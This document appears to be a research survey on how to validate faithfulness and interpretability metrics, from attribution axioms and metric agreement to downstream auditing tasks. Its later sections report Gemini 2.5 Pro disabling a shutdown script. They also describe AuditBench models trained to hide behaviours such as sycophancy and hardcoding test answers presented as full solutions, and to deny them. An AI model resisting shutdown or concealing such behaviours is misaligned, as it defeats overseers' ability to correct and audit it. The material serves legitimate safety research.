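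A model with one feature shows why this is a problem. Suppose a credit model gives a score of 0.2 at a baseline income of $20,000 and 0.7 to an applicant who earns $40,000. Completeness requires the attribution to income to be 0.5. The score could rise steadily with income, or it could peak at 0.9 at $35,000 and be falling by $40,000. A small pay rise would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second, but the attribution is the same. Linearity extends the problem to models that add the effects of other features.

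The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and must decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as a rising or a falling score. Let a be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models of the first kind, and b the lowest chance over all models of the second kind. No rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee that a + b is greater than 1, which is the value given by tossing a coin.

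Two conditions must hold. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside that range is enough. The class of models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

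The guarantee covers the worst model of each kind, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study average performance, both for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets, and again find that these methods can fail. They cite a study of clinical trials as an example of the inference they criticise. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A criterion that raises the result by 0.2 when applied alone and lowers it by 0.2 when added to another criterion would also have a Shapley value of zero.

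The theorems do not rule out other methods. The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas complete and linear methods can get this effect wrong because they also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly. For example, scoring the applicant at $39,000 and $41,000 shows how a small pay rise affects the score, without any attribution.

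In the credit example, the attribution of 0.5 still correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but it is misleading if someone reads it as advice. Shanklin and colleagues called faithfulness incompletely specified because of this kind of ambiguity.

### Axioms for a claimed algorithm

Attribution axioms don't cover the steps between input and output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose axioms for those steps, based on a technique for analysing computer programs. The analyst divides the network into components and writes a program with one step per component. For each step, the analyst also supplies a translation from the network's activations to the program's symbols and another from symbols back to activations.

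Their main example is a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. One such formula is "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", which is true if x₁ is true and x₂ is false. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables. According to the proposed interpretation, the first part of the network identifies the clauses, and the second tries out different assignments of true and false to the variables, of which there are at most 32. Four axioms state what has to match:

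- **Prefix equivalence:** run both the network and the program from the start up to a given step. The symbols read from the network's activations equal the program's symbols.
- **Component equivalence:** give one step of the program the symbols read from the network just before that step. Its result equals the symbols read from the network just after.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replace everything in the network up to a given step with the program, translate the result into activations, and let the rest of the network finish. The final answer stays the same.
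- **Component replaceability:** do the same for a single step, leaving the earlier part of the network in place.

Each statement must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution. An analyst estimates ε by counting failures on test inputs. For example, 20 failures in 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. This test doesn't require knowing the true explanation, because it only compares the network with the proposed program.

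Testing each step separately is not enough, because the errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 20%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) had given evidence for conditions like the two component axioms, but not for conditions like the two prefix axioms. They applied their axioms to that model too, and present evidence that both interpretations satisfy them.

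The axioms are stricter than interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only final outputs. A flexible translation that reads symbols from activations could, like a probe, find information that the network never uses. The replaceability axioms guard against this by requiring the rest of the network to work with the program's symbols.

The axioms do not guarantee a unique explanation. In one of Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, two interpretations of the output neuron disagreed only on a combination of activations that no input produces. All four axioms cover only inputs from the chosen distribution, so both interpretations would pass or fail together. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Their two case studies are small transformers with one task each, and the axioms require discrete symbols and outputs. It is therefore unclear how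 well the axioms would work for a language model.

### The principles of AXE

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* applies the same approach to metrics. It sets out three principles for scoring attributions:

- **Local contextualization:** the best explanation may differ from one input to another.
- **Model relativism:** the best explanation may differ from one model to another.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score must not depend on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the real data.

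The first two principles exclude metrics that compare every explanation with a fixed answer. A common benchmark for linear models uses the coefficients as the answer for every input. It can give an explanation the same agreement scores for a model with coefficients 0.99 and 0.01 as for one with 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in the first model. The third principle excludes deletion metrics.

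Whether the first principle is reasonable depends on what an attribution is meant to describe. If it describes how sensitive a linear model is to each feature, the coefficients are the correct explanation for every input. The principle makes more sense if an attribution describes how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

The paper's own metric, AXE, scores an explanation by how well the features it ranks highest predict the model's output. For each input, AXE takes the n highest-ranked features, finds the k real examples most similar to the input in those features, and predicts the model's output from the model's outputs on those examples. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

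In one example, the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive. For an input at (2, 2), an explanation that cites the first feature scores about 1, because examples with a similar first feature all have an output of 1. An explanation that cites the second feature scores about 0.5, because only about half of the examples with a similar second feature have an output of 1. A metric that makes random changes to the cited feature gives both explanations zero unless the changes are large enough to push the first feature below 0. Changes that large often produce unrealistic inputs.

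The main test used models that decided by race or gender on real data but were built to behave differently on artificial inputs, so that LIME or SHAP would cite a harmless decoy feature. The researchers wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a decoy, and checked which scored higher. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten settings, at 0.96 to 1.00 compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for the decoys. A metric that changes the cited feature failed in three settings, and one that changes the uncited features failed in seven.

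AXE would do worse with a decoy that was strongly correlated with the protected feature. In the earlier example where x₂ always equals x₁, every input with x₂ = 1 has an output of 1, so an explanation that cites x₂ gets a perfect score even though the program never reads x₂. Similarly, if postcode almost determined race in a lender's data, AXE could hardly distinguish "postcode" from "race" as the reason for a rejection.

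*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, makes this problem clearer. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different mechanisms. The follow-up strengthens model relativism by requiring a metric to favour different explanations for models in the set whose mechanisms differ. But AXE uses only the data, the explanations and the model's predictions on the data, so it gives an explanation the same score for any two models with identical predictions on the data, even if one returns x₁ and the other returns x₂. The stronger principle therefore conflicts with on-manifold evaluation in this case, because the models' outputs differ only on inputs outside the data. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE can distinguish models in the set that make different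 predictions.

### The metric as the definition

The most extreme stipulation defines a faithful explanation as one that scores well on a chosen metric, which makes the metric valid by definition. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* asks why anyone would then use LIME or SHAP instead of searching directly for the explanation with the best score.

Zhou and Shah used a search to explain a film-review classifier, ranking the words in each sentence to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The sentences averaged 19 words, too many to try every ordering, so the search built a ranking one word at a time and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and still scored higher than LIME on the same measure.

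The winning explanations mostly did not exploit quirks of the metric. They also did well on three of four other metrics based on changing the input. On the fourth, random explanations ranked first, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in that metric.

They also tested the methods on classifiers with a partly known mechanism. They gave the reviews random labels, then added sentences or substituted words that revealed the label, so that a classifier could succeed only by using those clues. The table compares the target score on the ordinary classifier with precision on two of the retrained classifiers. Precision is the share of the clue words that a method ranks in its top k, where k is the number of clue words.

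| Method | Target score | Precision, added sentences | Precision, substituted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Word omission | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The plain gradient has by far the lowest target score of any real method and is at or near the bottom on most of the other metrics. Yet it found the added sentences about as well as the best methods. If the target score defined faithfulness, the gradient would be much less faithful than LIME. The comparison is imperfect because the target scores come from a different classifier. A fairer test would compute both measures on the retrained classifiers. Zhou and Shah attribute the gap to a mismatch between how the metrics work and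 the kind of clue the classifier uses.

They also explain why finding planted clues is a different kind of test from comprehensiveness. An explanation method can calculate its own comprehensiveness score and improve it, because the score uses no hidden information. The planted clues are hidden from the method, just as test labels are hidden from a classifier.

Researchers can also define faithfulness as agreement with a chosen explanation method, such as the plain gradient. That method will then always rank first. This definition is formally as valid as one based on comprehensiveness, so preferring either requires a reason from outside the definitions.

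The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built around a classifier is a harder case for this definition of faithfulness. On a dataset of yes/no questions, it raised the combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 1.00, the highest possible total. (They reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both.) The wrapper recognised 99% of whole inputs, so the predictions and explanations almost always stayed the same. A defender of the definition could reply that the wrapped classifier is a different function, which does depend on the cited words in the way the metrics measure. That reply is consistent, but it makes faithfulness mostly about how a classifier handles partial texts that nobody writes.

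Hsia and colleagues found a similar weakness in EVAL-X, a metric designed for systems that select a few words from a text and then classify it from those words alone. The selected words can become a code, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". To detect such codes, EVAL-X trains a separate model on randomly masked texts with their true labels and checks whether it can predict the label from the selected words. To pass this test, the researchers took the predicted class and selected the ten words in the review most typical of that class in the training data. These words still encode the prediction and contain no other information about how the classifier reached it. The separate model predicted the label correctly from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the full system, a small enough drop to pass the test.

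### The case for axioms

Defenders can reply that axioms are useful even if they do not single out the true explanation, because they exclude known errors. For example, Janzing and colleagues stated the sensitivity axiom for the model instead of the game, which let them prove that conditional draws give credit to a feature the model ignores. They note that the developers of SHAP have since changed one of its main tools to use independent draws. The prefix axioms likewise showed that evidence was missing from the analysis of modular addition. Axioms used this way resemble negative controls, and passing them is similarly weak evidence.

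Axioms also make choices explicit. Two people who disagree about SHAP scores may not realise that they filled in the unknown features differently. Once that choice is written down, they can discuss whether a loan applicant needs to know which inputs the lender's program uses or which information predicts its decisions. Axioms don't settle that question, but they can keep people from accepting a software default without noticing.

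Hsia and colleagues criticise current metrics but hope for better definitions, and cite differential privacy as a precedent. Researchers proposed and criticised many formal definitions of privacy before settling on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system releases. Definitions of faithfulness might improve in the same way, with the wrapper and the duplicated feature as test cases. The wrapper is the easier case, since few people would say it improved the explanations. Researchers still disagree about the right answer for the duplicated feature.

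## Agreement between metrics

Researchers with several unvalidated metrics can at least compare them. Tomsett and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method with several metrics instead of one. An explanation that scores well on all of them seems more trustworthy, but less so if the metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two metrics each rank a pair of explanations correctly 80% of the time, and there is no prior reason to prefer either explanation. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of pairs, and when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If they always err on the same pairs, they agree on every pair but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second metric adds no information.

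| Correlation between their errors | Pairs on which they agree | Probability of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.80 |

Frequent agreement between metrics can be a bad sign, and it is a poor measure of accuracy. Two metrics with independent errors would agree on 68% of pairs if each were right only 20% of the time. Two metrics that were each right 50% of the time would also agree on 68% of pairs if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

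### Shared construction

Metrics that work in similar ways are likely to make the same mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues note that the eight metrics they rebuilt all alter part of the input and score the change in the model's output. Comprehensiveness, for example, gives too low a score to an explanation that cites only "dull" when "mess" alone is enough for a negative verdict, because deleting "dull" leaves the verdict unchanged. Replacing "dull" with a neutral word or covering it with padding would also leave the verdict unchanged, so metrics based on these three edits would agree while all scoring the explanation too low.

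Adding metrics of the same kind helps little. If n metrics are equally noisy and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent metrics. For eight metrics with ρ = 0.5, that is about 1.8.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), two of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) metrics that Chanin audited, come from the same earlier paper, and both work by deleting SAE features. In the training runs on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher who used one to check the other with 500 deletions would have found that both indicated that training makes an SAE worse.

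### Two tuberculosis tests and no gold standard

Doctors often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test without knowing for certain who is ill. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both.

Everyone in two populations takes both tests. Each population has four possible results: both tests positive, both negative, or only one of the two positive. The four proportions add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent figures, making six in all. There are also six unknowns: the share of people who are ill in each population, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test. With p for the share who are ill, α for a false-positive rate and β for a false-negative rate,

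P(both positive) = p(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − p)α₁α₂

The other results have similar formulas, which gives six equations for six unknowns.

Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a US school district and a sanatorium.

| Population | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
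| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the school population and 71.7% of the sanatorium population had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found that the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The estimates match these results well, but the comparison checks only false negatives, and the 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data.

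The method depends on four conditions:

- **Independent errors:** among people who are ill, an error by one test does not make an error by the other more likely, and the same holds among people who are well.
- **Constant accuracy:** each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- **Different prevalence:** the share of people who are ill differs between the populations.
- **Better than chance:** the tests are right more often than a random guess would be.

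The last condition is necessary because the equations have a second solution, a mirror image of the first, that fits the test results equally well. In this example, the second solution would mean that 97% of the school population and 28% of the sanatorium population had tuberculosis, and that both tests were wrong at least 96% of the time.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests in a single population also supply enough information. Their results can form eight patterns, which give seven independent figures for seven unknowns. This avoids comparing populations but requires three tests with independent errors.

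### The same calculation for faithfulness metrics

Hui and Walter wrote about medicine, and the application to faithfulness metrics is this report's own. Each patient is replaced by a pair of explanations of the same output, one from LIME and one from a gradient method. Being ill corresponds to LIME's explanation being more faithful, and a positive test corresponds to a metric preferring it. The two populations could be film reviews and news articles. If the four conditions held, researchers could estimate how accurate two metrics are without knowing which explanation is more faithful in any pair.

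Independence is the condition that metrics are most likely to violate. Suppose two metrics are each right 80% of the time whichever explanation is better, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and LIME is better on 30% of film reviews and 70% of news articles. The equations would then give both metrics an accuracy of 91%. This answer would fit the data perfectly, because solving for six unknowns uses all the information in the data and leaves none to reveal the mistake. If the metrics always erred together, the equations would give 100%.

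Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two skin tests are more closely related, though the laboratory cultures suggest this did little harm. Even unrelated tests can share errors, because some cases are harder for every test. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) gives disease severity as an example. For metrics, the equivalent of a hard case is a pair of explanations that are almost equally faithful.

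With four tests, the data contain enough information to check whether the tests' errors are independent, but Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the usual checks work badly. They simulated tests A, B, C and D under 504 combinations of conditions, with related errors only in A and B. The checks correctly flagged A and B in 10 to 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged C and D in 50 to 65%. Ignoring the dependence typically made A and B look about 9 percentage points better at detecting illness than they were. Judging dependence from how the tests work is safer, and interpretability researchers can do this because they know exactly how each metric calculates its score.

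Assuming constant accuracy means assuming that a metric's validity transfers from one dataset or model to another. Using two models as the two populations is therefore risky. Zaman and Srivastava found that, on the same fact-checking task, Filler Tokens ranked most pairs correctly for Qwen but only a minority for Gemma. Using two datasets with the same model may be safer, but a metric could still be less accurate on texts that repeat the same evidence.

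Different prevalence is the easiest condition to satisfy. Researchers could replace the gradient method with random scores in one population, so that LIME would nearly always be better there. But this would also make those pairs easier to rank, which would violate the condition of constant accuracy.

Negative controls can help with the last condition. In Chan and colleagues' test, comprehensiveness usually scored real attributions higher than random ones, which is some evidence that it beats chance, at least when the competing attributions are poor. The case is weaker for chain-of-thought metrics, given Zaman and Srivastava's results. If both metrics were usually wrong, the mirror-image solution would be the true one, and researchers who discarded it would trust rankings that they should reverse.

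A rough estimate may still be better than the common practice of using SHAP as the reference for other attribution methods. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence does much less harm than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

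Psychologists look for more than agreement when they validate a measure. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate (convergent validity), and that these correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method (part of discriminant validity). If a questionnaire about anxiety correlates better with a questionnaire about honesty than with a clinician's assessment of anxiety, both questionnaires may mostly reflect how people fill in forms.

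Explanations could be scored on two traits, faithfulness and clarity, using two methods, deletion tests and language-model judges. If the judges' faithfulness ratings are valid, they should correlate better with deletion scores than with the same judges' clarity ratings. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* reports close agreement among several judges, but that does not satisfy this test because the judges all use the same method.

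Tomsett and colleagues provided early evidence on convergence in 2019, using one image classifier, four attribution methods and an edge detector. They compared three metrics:

- **Most relevant first** replaces pixels in order of their importance scores and averages the fall in the classifier's confidence, which should be large.
- **Least relevant first** uses the reverse order, so the fall should be small.
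- **Single pixel** replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the falls with the importance scores.

The metrics' scores were correlated across 10,000 images, separately for each attribution method and for the edge detector. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five correlations.

| Metrics compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel and most relevant first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
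| Single pixel and least relevant first | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Most relevant first, with average and with random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Two versions of the same metric that differed only in the replacement colour agreed most consistently. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics generally did not measure the same quantity. They claim only to show that metrics can be inconsistent, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) also reports disagreement for classifiers of tabular data.

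The positive correlations between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first metrics are suspicious. A faithful attribution should score high on one and low on the other, so the correlation should be negative if both metrics measure faithfulness. Unless the published figures reverse one of the scores, a positive correlation probably means that the classifier's confidence is fragile on some images and falls whichever pixels change. Two metrics could therefore correlate well across images because both respond to this fragility, which is a property of the prediction rather than the explanation. A test of discriminant validity is meant to expose this kind of agreement.

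### Training on one metric and testing on others

Sun and colleagues tested agreement between chain-of-thought metrics by training models to score better on one and checking whether the others improved. This can reveal more than correlations on existing chains of thought, because training rewards anything that raises the target score, including exploiting the metric's flaws. Exploiting a flaw in one metric should not raise scores on the others unless they share that flaw.

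The FaithMATE system has a model write several chains of thought for each question and scores them with the target metric. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

Zaman and Srivastava also tested five of the six metrics: CC-SHAP and the four that edit the chain of thought (Early Answering, Filler Tokens, Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing). The sixth edits the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain at a time, and measures the share of steps for which this changes the answer.

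| Trained on | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One editing metric | Each other editing metric | 45 of 72 (OpenBookQA), 51 of 72 (LogiQA) |
| One editing metric | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (both) |
| Unlearning | Each editing metric and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 (OpenBookQA), 23 of 25 (LogiQA) |

Training on one editing metric improved another only somewhat more often than the roughly half of cases expected by chance, and the gains were small. Gains between editing and unlearning metrics were more consistent. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this agreement is more valuable because the two kinds of metric have less in common. On OpenBookQA, training on Filler Tokens raised the unlearning score by 0.040, about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning itself, but training on Adding Mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

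These results are weaker evidence of validity because something other than faithfulness could have raised all the scores. Training also improved the models' accuracy on OpenBookQA in every configuration, but better answers cannot be the whole explanation, because most scores also rose on LogiQA, where accuracy barely changed on average. Greater confidence might be enough to explain the gains. The editing metrics measure how far the answer's probability falls, and that probability can fall further when the model starts out more confident. Training on randomly chosen chains would help test this. If the scores rose just as much, the gains would have little to do with faithfulness. Sun and colleagues say that they measure agreement between the metrics, not validity.

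Paraphrasing scores got worse in 8 of 12 cases when models were trained on Adding Mistakes. The two metrics reward opposite responses to edits in the chain of thought. If a model ignores its chain of thought, neither a planted mistake nor a rewording changes its answer, so the chain gets zero on Adding Mistakes and a perfect score on Paraphrasing. Training that makes the answer more sensitive to the text can therefore raise the first score and lower the second, even when both are measured correctly.

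### Similar and very different autoencoders

In Chanin's audit of SAE metrics, the metrics agreed more on a set of very different SAEs than on a set of similar ones. The rank correlation between metrics was +0.44 on the first set, which had four SAEs covering two designs with 50 or 100 features active at a time. It was +0.08 on the second set, which had four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, each trained three times. On the similar SAEs, two versions of sparse probing, one using a single SAE feature and the other using ten, had a correlation of −0.4.

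Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the metrics measure different things, because noise also lowers correlations. A standard formula from psychological testing is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 to 1. Suppose two metrics measure exactly the same quality. If both have a reliability of 0.8 on very different SAEs, they will correlate at 0.8. If the differences between SAEs shrink while the noise stays the same, their reliability might fall to 0.1, and they will correlate at 0.1. Noise does seem to be a large part of the problem here. For several metrics, each of the three training runs picked a different version as the best.

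The metrics agree least on similar SAEs, where developers most need guidance, since progress on SAEs usually comes from small changes to an existing design. Their moderate agreement on very different SAEs is also weak evidence of validity, because it may partly reflect an obvious difference between the SAEs, such as the number of active features, rather than the quality of those features.

### When metrics disagree

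If two metrics test the same claim and one explanation in each pair is more faithful than the other, at least one metric is wrong whenever they rank a pair in opposite orders. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least the rate of disagreement. For example, if they disagree on 30% of pairs, the less accurate metric is wrong on at least 15%. This holds even when the true order of every pair is unknown. Perfect agreement sets no limit on how often both metrics are wrong, because they could be making the same errors.

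The argument fails if the metrics test different claims, and Shanklin and colleagues think most do. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. When this happens, both metrics can be right.

Even when two metrics test the same claim, their disagreement does not show which one is wrong. A majority vote among three metrics is a poor way to decide, because two metrics that both delete words could outvote a better one that does not. Researchers need evidence from outside the comparison, such as a negative control.

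Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector, which makes no use of the classifier, as a control. They compared a metric that replaces the most relevant pixels first with one that replaces the least relevant first. The two metrics ranked the attribution methods in roughly opposite orders, which alone would not have shown which metric to trust. But the least-relevant-first metric gave its best scores to the edge detector, while the most-relevant-first metric ranked it low. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because edge-like maps mark large patches of a single colour as unimportant, and painting over those patches with an average colour removes little information from the picture. The edge detector can therefore score well because of what photographs look like, whatever the classifier does with them. This is good evidence against the least-relevant-first metric, but only weak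 evidence for the other metric.

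## Success at downstream tasks

Those who reject premise 1 of the regress argument judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict, repair or audit a model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it judged mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. In 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why they wanted a different test. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's, and there may be no such list. But an imperfect tool could still help to detect deception or debug a failure. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with such ambitious goals, they should already make some easier task possible. They looked for a task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability.

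Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, turned this into general advice. Researchers should choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then a "proxy task" that measures progress with today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. Reconstruction error does badly by this standard because nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

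Downstream tasks are useful because anyone can observe the result without knowing the true explanation. For example, researchers can count how many harmful requests a tool catches and compare it with a simpler tool. However, the task can be a poor stand-in for the goal. Nanda gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

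Success also means different things in different tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that an SAE feature may predict the sentiment of a text, or let a developer change the sentiment of the output, without being what the model uses to determine sentiment.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

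Prediction tests the content of an explanation most directly. If an explanation states what a model responds to, it also implies what the model will do when that changes. Nanda's team used such a prediction to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. If so, the model should comply once the prompt says which instruction takes priority, and it always did. This is evidence against a strong drive to avoid shutdown, which would have made the model keep resisting, but it does not exclude a weak drive that a clear order can override.

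*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level maths problem would also solve variants of it. For example, the organisers can generate any number of variants of a triangle problem by changing the side lengths. If the model gets most of the variants wrong, the correct label is "not robust". With 30 secret test problems and at least eight models, there will be roughly 240 cases. The organisers get the labels by running the models, so they don't have to plant a mechanism.

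However, entrants can do well here without understanding anything. In a preliminary test on one model, a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69% accuracy, and a probe on its activations reached 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The confidence classifier may work simply because confidence is lower when a model reaches an answer by luck. Testing explanations would require having someone make predictions from the explanation alone, as Zhong and colleagues did with their inferred rules.

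The predictions must also be about the model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades interpretation methods in five tiers. To reach the fifth and highest tier, an interpretation must suggest a real-world experiment that succeeds. Suppose a model predicts heart size from genes, an interpretation attributes the model's predictions to an interaction between two genes, and a laboratory confirms that the genes interact. The interpretation has led to a discovery in biology, but the model may have used neither gene. Sanchez and Yu therefore put faithfulness to the model in the first tier, as a basic requirement. Their main example is a method based on decision trees, whose rules people can read directly, but for a language model the first tier could be harder to meet than the fifth.

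### Changing behaviour

Repairing a model is unreliable evidence that someone understood the fault. For example, if editing a certain layer changes a fact, it doesn't follow that the model stores the fact in that layer. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that they could change facts by editing layers other than the one where a standard method located them, and that the method's results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit.

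Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted techniques for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at any chosen location. In one example the evidence from editing looked strong, but the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. Claims of localization based on editing therefore need a comparison with random locations as a negative control.

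Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how an edit can succeed through a route the model never normally uses, such as the pathways that Liu and Chen planted. Suppose two numbers inside a network play no part in how it normally chooses a verb. The first records whether the subject is plural, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but the network would answer "are" if an edit raised it to 1.

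| State | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Plural sentence | 2 | 0 |
| Singular sentence after the edit | 1 | 1 |

The edit copies the part of the plural state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). For the state (2, 0), that part is (1, 1), so the second number becomes 1 and the answer changes to "are". The diagonal direction correlates with plurals, and editing along it changes the answer, but the model does not use it. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this result that the direction carries the model's information about plurals.

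Edits to SAE features can mislead in another way. An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, so replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE had missed. A better edit changes only the chosen features and leaves the error in place:

new activation = old activation + decoder × (new feature values − old feature values)

This isolates the effect of the edit, but the new activation may still be one that the model never produces by itself.

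The size of an improvement can depend on details unrelated to the explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B in which F1 rose by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

### AuditBench

An audit for hidden behaviour succeeds only if a tool produces relevant evidence and an investigator notices it, forms the right hypothesis and checks it. To test this whole process, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, or hardcoding the answers to test cases and presenting the code as a full solution.

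The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either by having them imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour or by a stricter method, KTO, which also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

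The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each target model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
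|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion has the model continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. In the successful versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools gave no advantage over chat.

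Steering towards honesty is one of five white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations. The others are a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words). How much these tools helped depended on the training. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between their average success rate and that of chat alone.

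| Training against confession | Taught by documents | Taught by conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +6.7 | about 0 |
| KTO | −3.5 | −3.8 |

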